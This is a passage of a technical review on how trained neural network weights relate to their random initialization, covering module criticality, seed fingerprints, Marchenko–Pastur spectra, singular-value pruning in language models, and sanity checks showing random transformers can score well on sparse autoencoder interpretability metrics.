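How far a layer's weights moved during training did not consistently predict whether the layer was critical. In the MNIST network, neither the root-mean-square change in a layer's weights nor the largest change in any single weight showed a clear relation to robustness. In VGG16, the root-mean-square change tracked robustness, but the largest change did not. ResNet-50 showed a weak relation, which became less clear with weight decay and batch normalization.

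Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, tested two more measures on ResNet-18, resetting each convolutional layer separately instead of whole blocks. The largest singular value of $\delta W$ did not distinguish critical layers from the others, and the singular values of the weight matrices also looked similar in both groups.

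The total change in a matrix is a poor guide to its effect because the direction of the change also matters. Suppose two 256 × 256 matrices each change by a total of 1 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and each receives an input of length 1. A layer's output changes by 1 if the whole change lines up with the input, but by only about 1/16 if the change is spread randomly over all the entries. The largest singular value of the change distinguishes these cases, but it does not show whether real inputs lie in the affected direction or how strongly later layers respond.

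### Module criticality

Chatterji and colleagues proposed a measure that includes the effect on the network. They call each convolutional or linear layer a module. They move the weights of module $i$ along a straight line between their initial values $\theta_i^0$ and final values $\theta_i^F$:

$$\theta_i^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0 + \alpha\,\theta_i^F$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the module is fully trained, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is back at its starting point. They also add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights. The module's criticality is the smallest value of

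$$\frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta_i^F - \theta_i^0\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

that keeps the average training error at or below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, with $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ both between 0 and 1. Criticality is low if the module can go most of the way back and tolerates a lot of noise along the path. For example, if the weights moved a distance of 10 and the network tolerates $\alpha = 0.1$ with $\sigma = 0.05$, the value is 400. If it tolerates only $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the value is 160,000.

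Adding up the values for all modules gives a score for the whole network. Chatterji and colleagues used it to rank nine architectures by the gap between training and test error on CIFAR-10. The score ordered 28 of the 36 pairs correctly, compared with 25 for total distance from initialization. This is a modest improvement on a small sample, but the score also did better than distance on CIFAR-100.

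Criticality measures how much the network depends on a module's training, not on its random values, so a module with low criticality can still be in use. If resetting a module fully to its initial values does not hurt the network's performance, then $\alpha = 0$ and the module's criticality is zero, even if new random values would ruin that performance. The upper layers of the MNIST network would score close to zero for this reason.

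### Resets in transformers

*Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) applied module criticality to translation models and compared it with deleting components. It treats resetting a component to its initial values as a milder form of deletion, because the initial weights have a mean of zero. But a random matrix with mean zero can still transform its input strongly. In the MNIST network, resetting an upper layer to its initial values was harmless, while deleting that layer's output would have cut off the signal. Treating a reset as mild deletion is more reasonable for a transformer, because its residual stream carries the signal past each component.

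*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes giving the feed-forward network in one block of a trained 12-layer GPT-2 new random values while keeping the rest of the model fixed. If the model gets worse, this test alone cannot show whether it lost something the layer learned or only the initial random values that other layers had adapted to. Restoring those initial values would distinguish the two explanations, but it requires a saved copy of the untrained model.

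In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), researchers gave single layers of BERT, a pretrained language model, new random values and then fine-tuned the model on three language tasks. The resets had little effect on the final results, except when the researchers reset the first layer for CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Fine-tuning can train the reset layer or adapt the others to it, so the result does not show that the pretrained model did not use the layer's original values.

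### Traces of the seed in a finished model

Researchers have recently found that a trained language model can still contain a detectable trace of the seed that generated its initial weights.

The trace begins as a bias in the untrained model. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded the most probable next token for each sequence. With one seed, a GPT-2-style model of 1.2 billion parameters chose the same token for 10.2% of sequences of length 1,024. An even spread over the vocabulary of about 50,000 would give each token 0.002%. With another seed, the model favoured a different token, although the embedding table was the same. The bias was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, which chose no token for more than 0.09% of sequences.

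Li and colleagues explain the bias with a simplified model. As the angle formula for random ReLU layers predicts, one such layer gives two unrelated inputs a cosine of about $1/\pi$, or 0.32. Untrained attention then roughly averages the vectors of all $T$ tokens in a sequence, which keeps what they share but shrinks the differences. This raises the cosine between two sequences to

$$\frac{T}{T + \pi - 1}$$

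For 128 tokens this is 0.98. The final vectors of all sequences therefore point in nearly the same direction, which depends on the random weights, so the model gives higher probability to tokens whose unembedding vectors lie close to that direction.

Training mostly erases these preferences. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's outputs before and after training on the same 10,000 random sequences. For each of the tokens with the strongest initial bias, it ranked the sequences by the token's probability and correlated the two rankings. The average Kendall correlation was only about 0.006, which means that the untrained and trained models order 50.3% of pairs of sequences the same way, compared with 50% by chance. For a single token, random variation is about as large as this effect, so the method has to combine many outputs to detect it.

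Their detection test uses random input vectors and can compare the models' final hidden states as well as their token scores. Tong and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. The hidden states of each trained model matched those of its initial version, with $p$-values below 0.003. In the follow-up by Li and colleagues, none of four comparisons with the wrong seed was significant at the 0.01 level, even though all the models had trained on the same data in the same order. Four seeds are a small sample, and one of the wrong-seed comparisons came fairly close, with a $p$-value of 0.035.

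Li and colleagues also detected the relationship between LLaMA-2-7B and five models derived from it, including CodeLlama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens. This is weaker evidence about initialization because the derived models started from LLaMA-2's trained weights, so they inherited what it had learned as well as any remaining trace of its seed.

*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that generated text can reveal which model produced it even when the models trained on exactly the same data, and that a different random seed can be enough to make their text distinguishable. The seed could do this by sending training towards a different solution, even if nothing of the initial weights remained.

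Detecting a seed also does not show that the model needs the random values the seed generated. A trained matrix is $W_0 + \delta W$, so some correlation with $W_0$ can remain because training never removed it. The frozen blocks of ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 are an extreme case, since their weights match their initial values exactly. Anyone with the seed could identify them, yet a network trained without those blocks did equally well. The upper layers of the MNIST network also worked with their exact initial values, but new random values reduced accuracy to chance.

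## The random-looking part of trained weight spectra

Resetting or redrawing a layer changes all its weights. Within a single matrix, training usually changes some directions strongly and leaves the others looking random. Researchers separate these two parts by their singular values, but they disagree about whether a trained network needs the random-looking part.

### What the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts

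We can write any $m \times n$ weight matrix (with $m \le n$) as a sum of $m$ simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nu_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $v_k$ are perpendicular input directions and the $u_k$ are perpendicular output directions, all of length 1. The matrix maps $v_k$ to $u_k$ scaled by the singular value $\nu_k$. Removing a singular value means setting $\nu_k$ to zero, so the layer's output no longer depends on the input's component along $v_k$.

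For a random matrix whose entries have standard deviation $s$, the Marchenko–Pastur edges are $\nu_\pm = s\sqrt{n}\,(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n})$, and the density of singular values between them is

$$P(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}}{\pi s^2 m\,\nu}$$

For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix with $s = 0.02$, $s\sqrt n$ is 1.28 and $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.5, so the edges are 0.64 and 1.92. The largest singular value of a random matrix varies a little around the upper edge. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) therefore counts a value as an outlier only if it exceeds the upper edge by more than this variation. For a matrix of this size, the variation is a few thousandths, so a singular value of 2 is clear evidence of structure.

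Singular values can also fall below the bulk. If training shrinks one of the singular values in this example to 0.3, it is as much an outlier as a value of 2.5. This cannot happen in a square matrix, because the lower edge of its bulk is 0. A small singular value can therefore be an ordinary part of a random bulk or a sign of learning, depending on the shape of the matrix.

A learned change can also leave no outlier, as with the small gradient step that Ba and colleagues analysed. Suppose training adds one piece $\theta\,uv^\top$ to a random matrix. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use a theorem that the piece produces an outlier only if $\theta$ exceeds $s(mn)^{1/4}$, or 0.905 in the example. A piece with $\theta = 2$ shows up as a singular value of 2.49, because the random part inflates it, but a piece with $\theta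 = 0.8$ produces no outlier. The hidden piece can still contribute more to the output than all the random weights. If the matrix maps 4,096 inputs to 1,024 outputs, the random weights turn an input of length 1 along $v$ into an output of length 0.64, while the hidden piece contributes an output of length 0.8.

### Testing whether singular vectors are random

The singular vectors provide a separate check. In a random matrix they point in uniformly random directions, so each vector's $m$ entries look like draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.044 for 512 entries. Physicists call this the Porter–Thomas distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the entries against this distribution gives a $p$-value, which averages 0.5 for random vectors. A run of low $p$-values among neighbouring vectors therefore suggests that training shaped them.

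Another measure, the inverse participation ratio, adds up the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries. It is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and about $3/m$ for a random vector with $m$ entries, or 0.006 for 512 entries. A high value means the direction depends on only a few inputs.

The gaps between neighbouring singular values are also predictable, because the singular values of a random matrix are rarely very close together. If we rescale the gaps to average 1, only 0.8% are smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5% for points placed independently. Thamm and colleagues tested the gaps in layers of eight trained image classifiers, including the large networks AlexNet and VGG, and could not reject the random-matrix prediction for any of them at the 5% level.

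Passing the gap test is weak evidence that a matrix has learned nothing. Networks trained far from the lazy regime passed it too, although their spectra had many outliers. The vector test is more sensitive, but it can miss a learned direction that mixes all the inputs in irregular proportions.

### Evidence that the bulk is noise

Martin and Mahoney's early studies of trained weight spectra only partly support the idea of a random bulk. As Thamm and colleagues summarize them, smaller or older networks had a scale that separated signal from noise, while the most advanced networks had heavy tails. In a heavy-tailed spectrum, the density of the squared singular values $\lambda$ falls off gradually, roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, with no clear edge. According to *Diffract* (2026), $\alpha$ usually lies between 1.5 and 5, and better models tend to have lower values. According to *SETOL* (2025),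 a theory that builds on this work, outliers carry much of the information that lets a network generalize. Thamm and colleagues doubt that the tails follow a power law, which their tests rejected for six of eight layers.

Removing singular values gives more direct evidence. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In the first layer of a fully connected network, the singular vectors looked random except for the 14.3% with singular values above 2.3, close to the fitted Marchenko–Pastur edge of about 2. In one layer of a convolutional network, they could remove about 90% of the singular values, smallest first, before training accuracy fell sharply.

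They also shuffled some of the training labels, so that the networks had to memorize wrong answers. When all the labels were random, accuracy on the training images fell sharply once they removed more than 30% of the values in the same convolutional layer. The memorized answers depended mostly on intermediate singular values, whose vectors had passed the test for randomness, so passing that test does not rule out learned information.

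With 40% of the labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values in the hidden layers of the fully connected network raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. Staats and colleagues also shrank the outliers to undo the inflation caused by the random part, like reducing 2.49 to 2 in the earlier example. Across their experiments, the full procedure improved test accuracy by up to 6%. The improvement probably came from deleting both wrong answers the network had learned and leftover initial values. Networks that were trained long after fitting every training label gained nothing, perhaps because the memorized labels had spread into the larger singular values.

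Sharma, Ash and Misra reported in 2023 that removing small singular values can also improve language models, and called the method layer-selective rank reduction. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow note in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) that Sharma and colleagues evaluated the reduced models without further fine-tuning. As its name suggests, the method reduces selected layers, so a gain shows that some matrices have dispensable or harmful directions, but not that the small singular values of every matrix are noise.

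### Where to put the cut-off

To remove the bulk, we first have to estimate where it ends, because training changes the variance of the weights and the initialization rule no longer gives the edge. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two methods. The first estimates the noise level from the middle 60% of the singular values, and the second smooths the spectrum and fits a Marchenko–Pastur curve to it. In the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the first method gave 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values and the second gave 260. After they removed the bulk from all layers of a convolutional network, it had the same accuracy, 76.3%, with either cut-off.

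Nishikawa and colleagues scored each cut-off by how closely the remaining singular vectors should match those of the true signal. This calculation assumes the matrix is a signal plus independent noise, so it cannot test whether the bulk is noise. One way to test that is to remove the bulk, the singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range. When they did this to an MNIST network, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the number of errors.

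Matrices within one network can also differ greatly in how well they fit the Marchenko–Pastur law. Berlyand and colleagues show one matrix from an image transformer that follows the law closely, with 99.73% of its singular values in the bulk, and another from the same model that fits poorly, with 73% there.

### Learned directions in BERT, Pythia and Llama

*Small Singular Values Matter* examines BERT, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, the query matrices had clear outliers, while the attention-output matrices were closer to the random prediction.

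To find out whether the outliers reflect the data, Staats and colleagues fed text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. Its eigenvectors $f_j$ are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary without being correlated. They then measured how closely each singular vector $v_k$ matches one of these directions:

$$O_k = \max_j |v_k\cdot f_j|$$

For a random vector in BERT's 768 dimensions, this overlap would be about 0.12. In one of BERT's up-projections (the first matrix of an MLP), it exceeded 0.5 for singular values above and below the Marchenko–Pastur range and was much lower inside it. An attention-output matrix from the middle of Pythia had no outliers and no notable overlap.

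High overlap is good evidence that training shaped a direction, but directions with low overlap can still affect the network's output. A frozen random matrix has low overlap everywhere, and every input still passes through it.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Staats and colleagues could follow these changes. The large singular values overlapped with the data after only 1,000 training steps, but in the MLP matrices, the overlap at the smallest values appeared much later.

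They then ranked the singular values of each matrix by size and split them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in every layer of Pythia, for one kind of matrix at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest singular values did the most damage for every kind of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did steadily less damage, while the attention-output matrices depended on only a few large ones.

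In the two MLP matrices, however, the up-projection and the down-projection, removing the smallest decile of singular values did more damage than removing deciles from the middle. These matrices are rectangular, and training had pushed some of their singular values below the random range. The result is therefore evidence about these small outliers, which show signs of learning, and not about the bulk. The evidence about the bulk comes from the milder damage caused by removing intermediate values, especially from the query, key and value matrices.

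A shrunken singular value can still matter if the inputs are large in the corresponding direction. For example, an input component of 20 contributes 6 to the output when the singular value is 0.3. Training may have reduced the component to a useful level, and setting the singular value to zero removes it.

The effect also depends on what later parts of the network do with the output. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final hidden state of ten language models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding stretches least. These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. Most tokens are so unlikely that changing their scores has no visible effect. But if "cup" and "glass" are nearly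 tied, a small change in the difference between their scores can reverse the prediction. Xu found that these directions contain a large share of such differences.

### Removal before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning affects the importance of small singular values. They used BERT and BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and removed one decile of singular values at a time from all matrices except the embeddings. When they removed the smallest decile first and then fine-tuned the model, accuracy stayed within the normal variation across five runs. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the smallest decile, accuracy fell sharply. Removing the largest decile did serious damage in either order.

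They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values, and that removing these values after alignment training could undo the alignment. They also use this result to reconcile two earlier findings. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before compressing them and found the small values essential, while Sharma and colleagues removed the small values without fine-tuning and saw improvements.

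However, another possible explanation is that fine-tuning repaired the damage when the removal came first. It could have adjusted the remaining weights to compensate or rebuilt the deleted directions, whereas no training followed the removal made after fine-tuning. The original model might therefore have depended on its small singular values just as much as the fine-tuned one. Measuring the pretrained model's loss immediately after the removal would help to separate these explanations, as would checking where in the spectrum fine-tuning changes the weights. The experiment did not test alignment, so the warning about it is an extrapolation from a question-answering task.

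### Removing bulk values from larger language models

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, removed singular values from the attention matrices of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared removing the outliers, which are the values above a cut-off, with removing the same number of values chosen at random from the bulk below it. The next table gives accuracy before and after removal on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Random guessing gives 25% on both.

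| Model | Values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | All 112,458 outliers | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 186,273 bulk values | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7,013 bulk values, value matrices only | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% |

The first two rows suggest that outliers matter much more, although the rows come from different models. But the cut-off for outliers is too low for square matrices. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance from the median squared singular value, which puts the cut-off for a square matrix at twice that median. The true edge for a purely random square matrix is about six times the median, so their rule would classify 31% of its singular values as outliers. It classified 37% as outliers in Llama 2's query matrices. Many of these "outliers" are therefore probably part of the random bulk, and removing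 all of them deletes more than a third of the singular values in each large attention matrix, including the strongest.

The result for Llama 3's value matrices is more surprising. Each is 1,024 × 4,096, the same shape as the earlier example. Removing about 219 of the roughly 805 values below the cut-off in each layer reduced MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing. The low cut-off cannot explain this, because every value below it is also below the true upper edge.

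The experiment does not prove that the model needs the random bulk. Dewage and colleagues set no lower cut-off, so their "bulk" includes any values that training pushed below the random range. Staats and colleagues found such small outliers in some value matrices of the closely related Llama 3.1. The experiment also used only one random selection of values. Repeating it, but removing values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range and values below that range in separate tests, would show which group the model needs.

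### Removing directions from layers that were never trained

An appendix to *Small Singular Values Matter* avoids this problem by testing layers whose weights are known to be random. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers with hidden layers of 512, 512, 256 and 256 units. They froze the first two layers of one classifier at their initial values. After training, they set singular values in the first two layers to zero until they had removed 80% of the sum of each layer's singular values, without retraining.

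| Network | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | 53.5% | 50% |
| First two layers frozen | 46% | Chance level |

Any spectral test would classify the frozen layers as pure noise, yet the network needed the part of their spectrum that was removed. The fully trained network lost much less performance, because training had concentrated its useful signals in a few large singular values.

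The Marchenko–Pastur law can be used to calculate how much of the signal such a removal destroys. Removing the smallest singular values of a random 512 × 512 matrix until 80% of the sum of all its singular values is gone leaves 49 of the 512. In a 512 × 3,072 matrix, like the first layer of a network that reads CIFAR-10 images, it leaves about 78 of 512. The singular vectors of a random matrix are unrelated to the images, so each picks up a similar share of a typical image. The 78 largest singular values therefore account for only about a quarter of the squared length of the layer's output. The second layer keeps about 30% of what reaches it.

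The trained layers above had learned to combine the full set of random features. The removal greatly changed their input, and there were no outliers to preserve the features they used. In the fully trained network, the largest singular directions matched features that the later layers use, so removing the rest changed the relevant signals much less.

The same appendix describes a similar test in the lazy regime. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 44% accuracy when trained lazily and 53% when trained normally. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values from all three layers hardly affected the normally trained network but significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy.

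Much of that damage probably came from the first layer. In a random square matrix, the smallest 20% of singular values are close to zero and contribute less than 1% of the output's squared length. But the first layer is 512 × 3,072, and the singular values of a random matrix of that shape all lie well above zero. The smallest 20% contribute about 10% of the squared length, so removing them changes the output by nearly a third of its length. In a lazy network, the later layers can depend on the removed part because training has not concentrated the signal in the directions with larger singular values.

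### Why removing directions differs from redrawing them

Removing singular values from a frozen layer reduces the number of directions that reach the later layers, and the layer's outputs no longer match those the later layers were trained on. Replacing the matrix with a new random draw also causes this mismatch, but it keeps the number of directions the same.

A redraw disturbs the input to the later layers more than the removal does. After the removal, the first layer's output before the ReLU still has a cosine of about 0.5 with the original, whereas after a redraw the cosine would be close to zero. Without retraining, we should expect a redraw to reduce accuracy to chance as well, as it did when Zhang and colleagues replaced whole layers of an MNIST network.

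Retraining the later layers would show how redrawing the matrix differs from the removal. With a redrawn matrix, accuracy should return to about 46%, because the new draw comes from the same distribution. After the removal, the network would have far fewer random directions to use. These might still be enough, since 78 random directions preserve squared distances between images to within about 16%. The collapse to chance may therefore have come more from the mismatch between the layers than from lost information. Staats and colleagues neither redrew the frozen layers nor retrained the network after the removal, so their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

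## Telling learned structure from random structure in interpretability experiments

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network computes its outputs. Their explanations can wrongly leave out random-looking matrices that the network depends on, such as those in the frozen layers of Staats and colleagues. Researchers can also mistakenly credit training for structure that an untrained network has too.

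### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular interpretability tool that invites this opposite mistake. A single number in a model's residual stream rarely has a clear meaning, so an SAE rewrites the whole activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

An encoder computes the strengths $z_j$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder holds the directions $d_j$. Each $j$ is called a latent. Training makes the sum match $x$ as closely as possible. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept, such as legal language.

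An SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, so researchers usually automate the checking. A language model reads the passages where a latent is most active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on highlighted tokens in new passages. If the descriptions predict the activity well, the SAE gets a high auto-interpretability score.

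Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the model having been trained. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model at step 0, with its original initial weights
- a model with every matrix redrawn as Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
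- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding kept
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs $x$ were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

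The control suggests that the scores come partly from latents that track single tokens. A random network keeps different tokens' vectors nearly perpendicular, and the residual stream carries them to later layers, so an SAE can find a direction for each common token. A latent that is active only on the word "trainers" is easy to describe. If the word gets a new vector each time it appears, the SAE has no such direction to find. Random layers may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input was a sparse mixture of features. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

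The trained and random models differed in how many different tokens activate a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens, which is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions. In the random versions, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, found that single-token features were concentrated in the first layer, which is consistent with the rise in trained models.

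### Replies from defenders of the method

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring. One would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse. Another pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to score, and that Anthropic had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. That SAE also found many single-token features, but Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the rest. A third commenter was not surprised that SAEs find features of the data rather than of the model.

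Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average score cannot show that SAEs have learned something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing. The entropy results support the defenders' prediction about quality, but it is still impossible to tell from the average score alone which kind of feature produced it.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a different measure that better separates trained models from random ones. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, which shares three of its four authors with Heap and colleagues' study, they trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, then measured how much each active output latent changes with each active input latent. With 32 active latents on each side, there are 1,024 such derivatives per token. Fewer of them were large in trained Pythia models than in re-initialized ones, so each output latent depended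 on fewer input latents. The gap widened when they also trained the SAEs to keep the derivatives small.

Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and the method covers one MLP at a time. They counted derivatives above fixed thresholds, so part of the gap could come from a difference in the overall scale of the two networks' activations.

### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random instead. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and compared an ordinary SAE with three baselines:

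- *Frozen decoder.* The directions $d_j$ stay at their random initial values.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each direction can move, but its cosine with its initial value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- *Frozen encoder.* The random projections that activate the latents stay fixed, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The frozen encoder is a set of random features with a trained readout, so its moderate success is unsurprising. The table gives results for one type of SAE with about 160 active latents per token. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

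| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also nearly matched the trained one in auto-interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so the usual metrics cannot be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, no single baseline matched trained SAEs on every metric. Their headline figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and their headline figure for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

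Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each comparison had only three runs per SAE, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen feature. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the features. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.691 and editing to 0.681.

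An edit that does nothing can get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of zero but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test supports their conclusion more directly, because they knew the true features. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE's own random initialization also affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama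 3 8B, and those that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features.

### Why single matrices and attention maps mislead

Explanations can also fail because they come from methods that examine one part of a network at a time. Wen and colleagues call such methods "myopic" in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). They trained small transformers on Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of several types. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". The trained models' attention typically did not exactly match the pattern suggested by the textbook method. That method keeps a stack of open brackets and looks at the top one, so one might expect attention to focus on the last unclosed bracket.

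Inserting a matched pair such as "[ ]" never changes which brackets may come next, so the pair's contributions to the second attention layer have to cancel. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with a simple first layer predicts optimally at any length if and only if it meets a balance condition of this kind.

Many attention patterns satisfy the condition. Suppose a head attends evenly to all positions, each opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and its closing partner contributes the negative of that vector. After "( [ ] {", the two square brackets cancel, and the sum contains "(" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. A later layer with access to the current depth, 2, can read off "{". The attention map is flat, and the stack is in the value vectors. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained to have more balanced attention handled longer sequences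 better.

Their pruning argument extends this to weight matrices. Like the proofs that good masks exist, it relies on the idea that two pruned transformers with weights from the same random draw can compute entirely different functions. The values in any one matrix were drawn without regard to either function, and only the masks, taken together across the network, determine which one it computes. This is an existence proof about pruned networks, so it does not show that functions are as well hidden in ordinarily trained networks.

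Zhong and Andreas draw a related lesson from random transformers, in which the frozen layers alone are not enough to identify the task that the trained embeddings make the model perform. They suggest that describing circuits from parameters, without natural data, may be "fundamentally limited".

One reply is that we can read matrices together. In Bietti and colleagues' induction head, we learn nothing from the random matrix $R$ by itself, and the trained key matrix $W_K$ responds to vectors that look arbitrary. But we can calculate the attention score $e_q^\top W_K R\, e_b$ for every pair of tokens $q$ and $b$ without using any text. The scores for identical tokens stand out, which shows what the head matches.

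The reply works well here because the path from $e_b$ to the score is linear. With MLPs in between, no single table describes the computation, and explaining it requires specifying which inputs occur. Trained embeddings provide part of that information because they determine which vectors can enter the first layer. But they do not show which combinations of tokens are common, so Zhong and Andreas's warning still applies to much of a large model.

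### Judging weights by their effect

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid these problems by splitting the weights into components and judging each by its effect on the output. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an attribution-based version in 2025. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components $P_1, P_2, \dots$, each as large as the full set of weights, and estimates how much component $c$ matters for an input from

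$$\sum_{i} \frac{\partial y}{\partial W_{i}}\,P_{c,i}$$

where $y$ is an output and $i$ runs over all the weights. This is a linear estimate of the change in $y$ if component $c$ were removed. Training then looks for simple components such that only a few are needed for any one input.

A linear estimate can be badly wrong in a nonlinear network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published later that year, removes components instead of relying on such an estimate. It splits each matrix into rank-one components and learns an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. It then multiplies the component by a random number between $g$ and 1. If $g = 0$, the method can shrink the component by any amount or delete it, but the output has to stay the same. Training keeps the importances as low as this requirement allows.

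Both methods should keep a random matrix that the network uses, because neither tests whether a matrix looks random. They could split $R$ in the induction head into a remainder and 65 pieces, each of which converts one token's embedding into its remapped version. A piece would matter only when the head copies that piece's token. Both methods should assign low importance to the leftover initial weights in $W_K$, which add only interference. These are predictions from how the methods work, not experimental results.

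A layer of random features would be harder to simplify. If the readout uses hundreds of features on every input, hundreds of pieces matter every time, and the decomposition is hardly simpler than the matrix. A piece's high importance also doesn't show that training produced it, because the methods are applied only to the final weights.

### Four tests on one matrix

To find out where a matrix's contribution comes from, we can compare four interventions on it. The first three leave the rest of the network unchanged.

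| Test | If the network still works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Set the matrix to zero | It does not need the matrix on the data tested | It needs learned values, these random values, or just a signal of about that size |
| Restore the initial values | It does not need what training added | It needs at least part of what training added |
| Redraw the matrix | It does not need these particular values | It needs the learned change, the original draw, or both |
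| Redraw, freeze, and retrain the rest | Some random matrix is good enough | The matrix has to be trained, or the retraining went badly |

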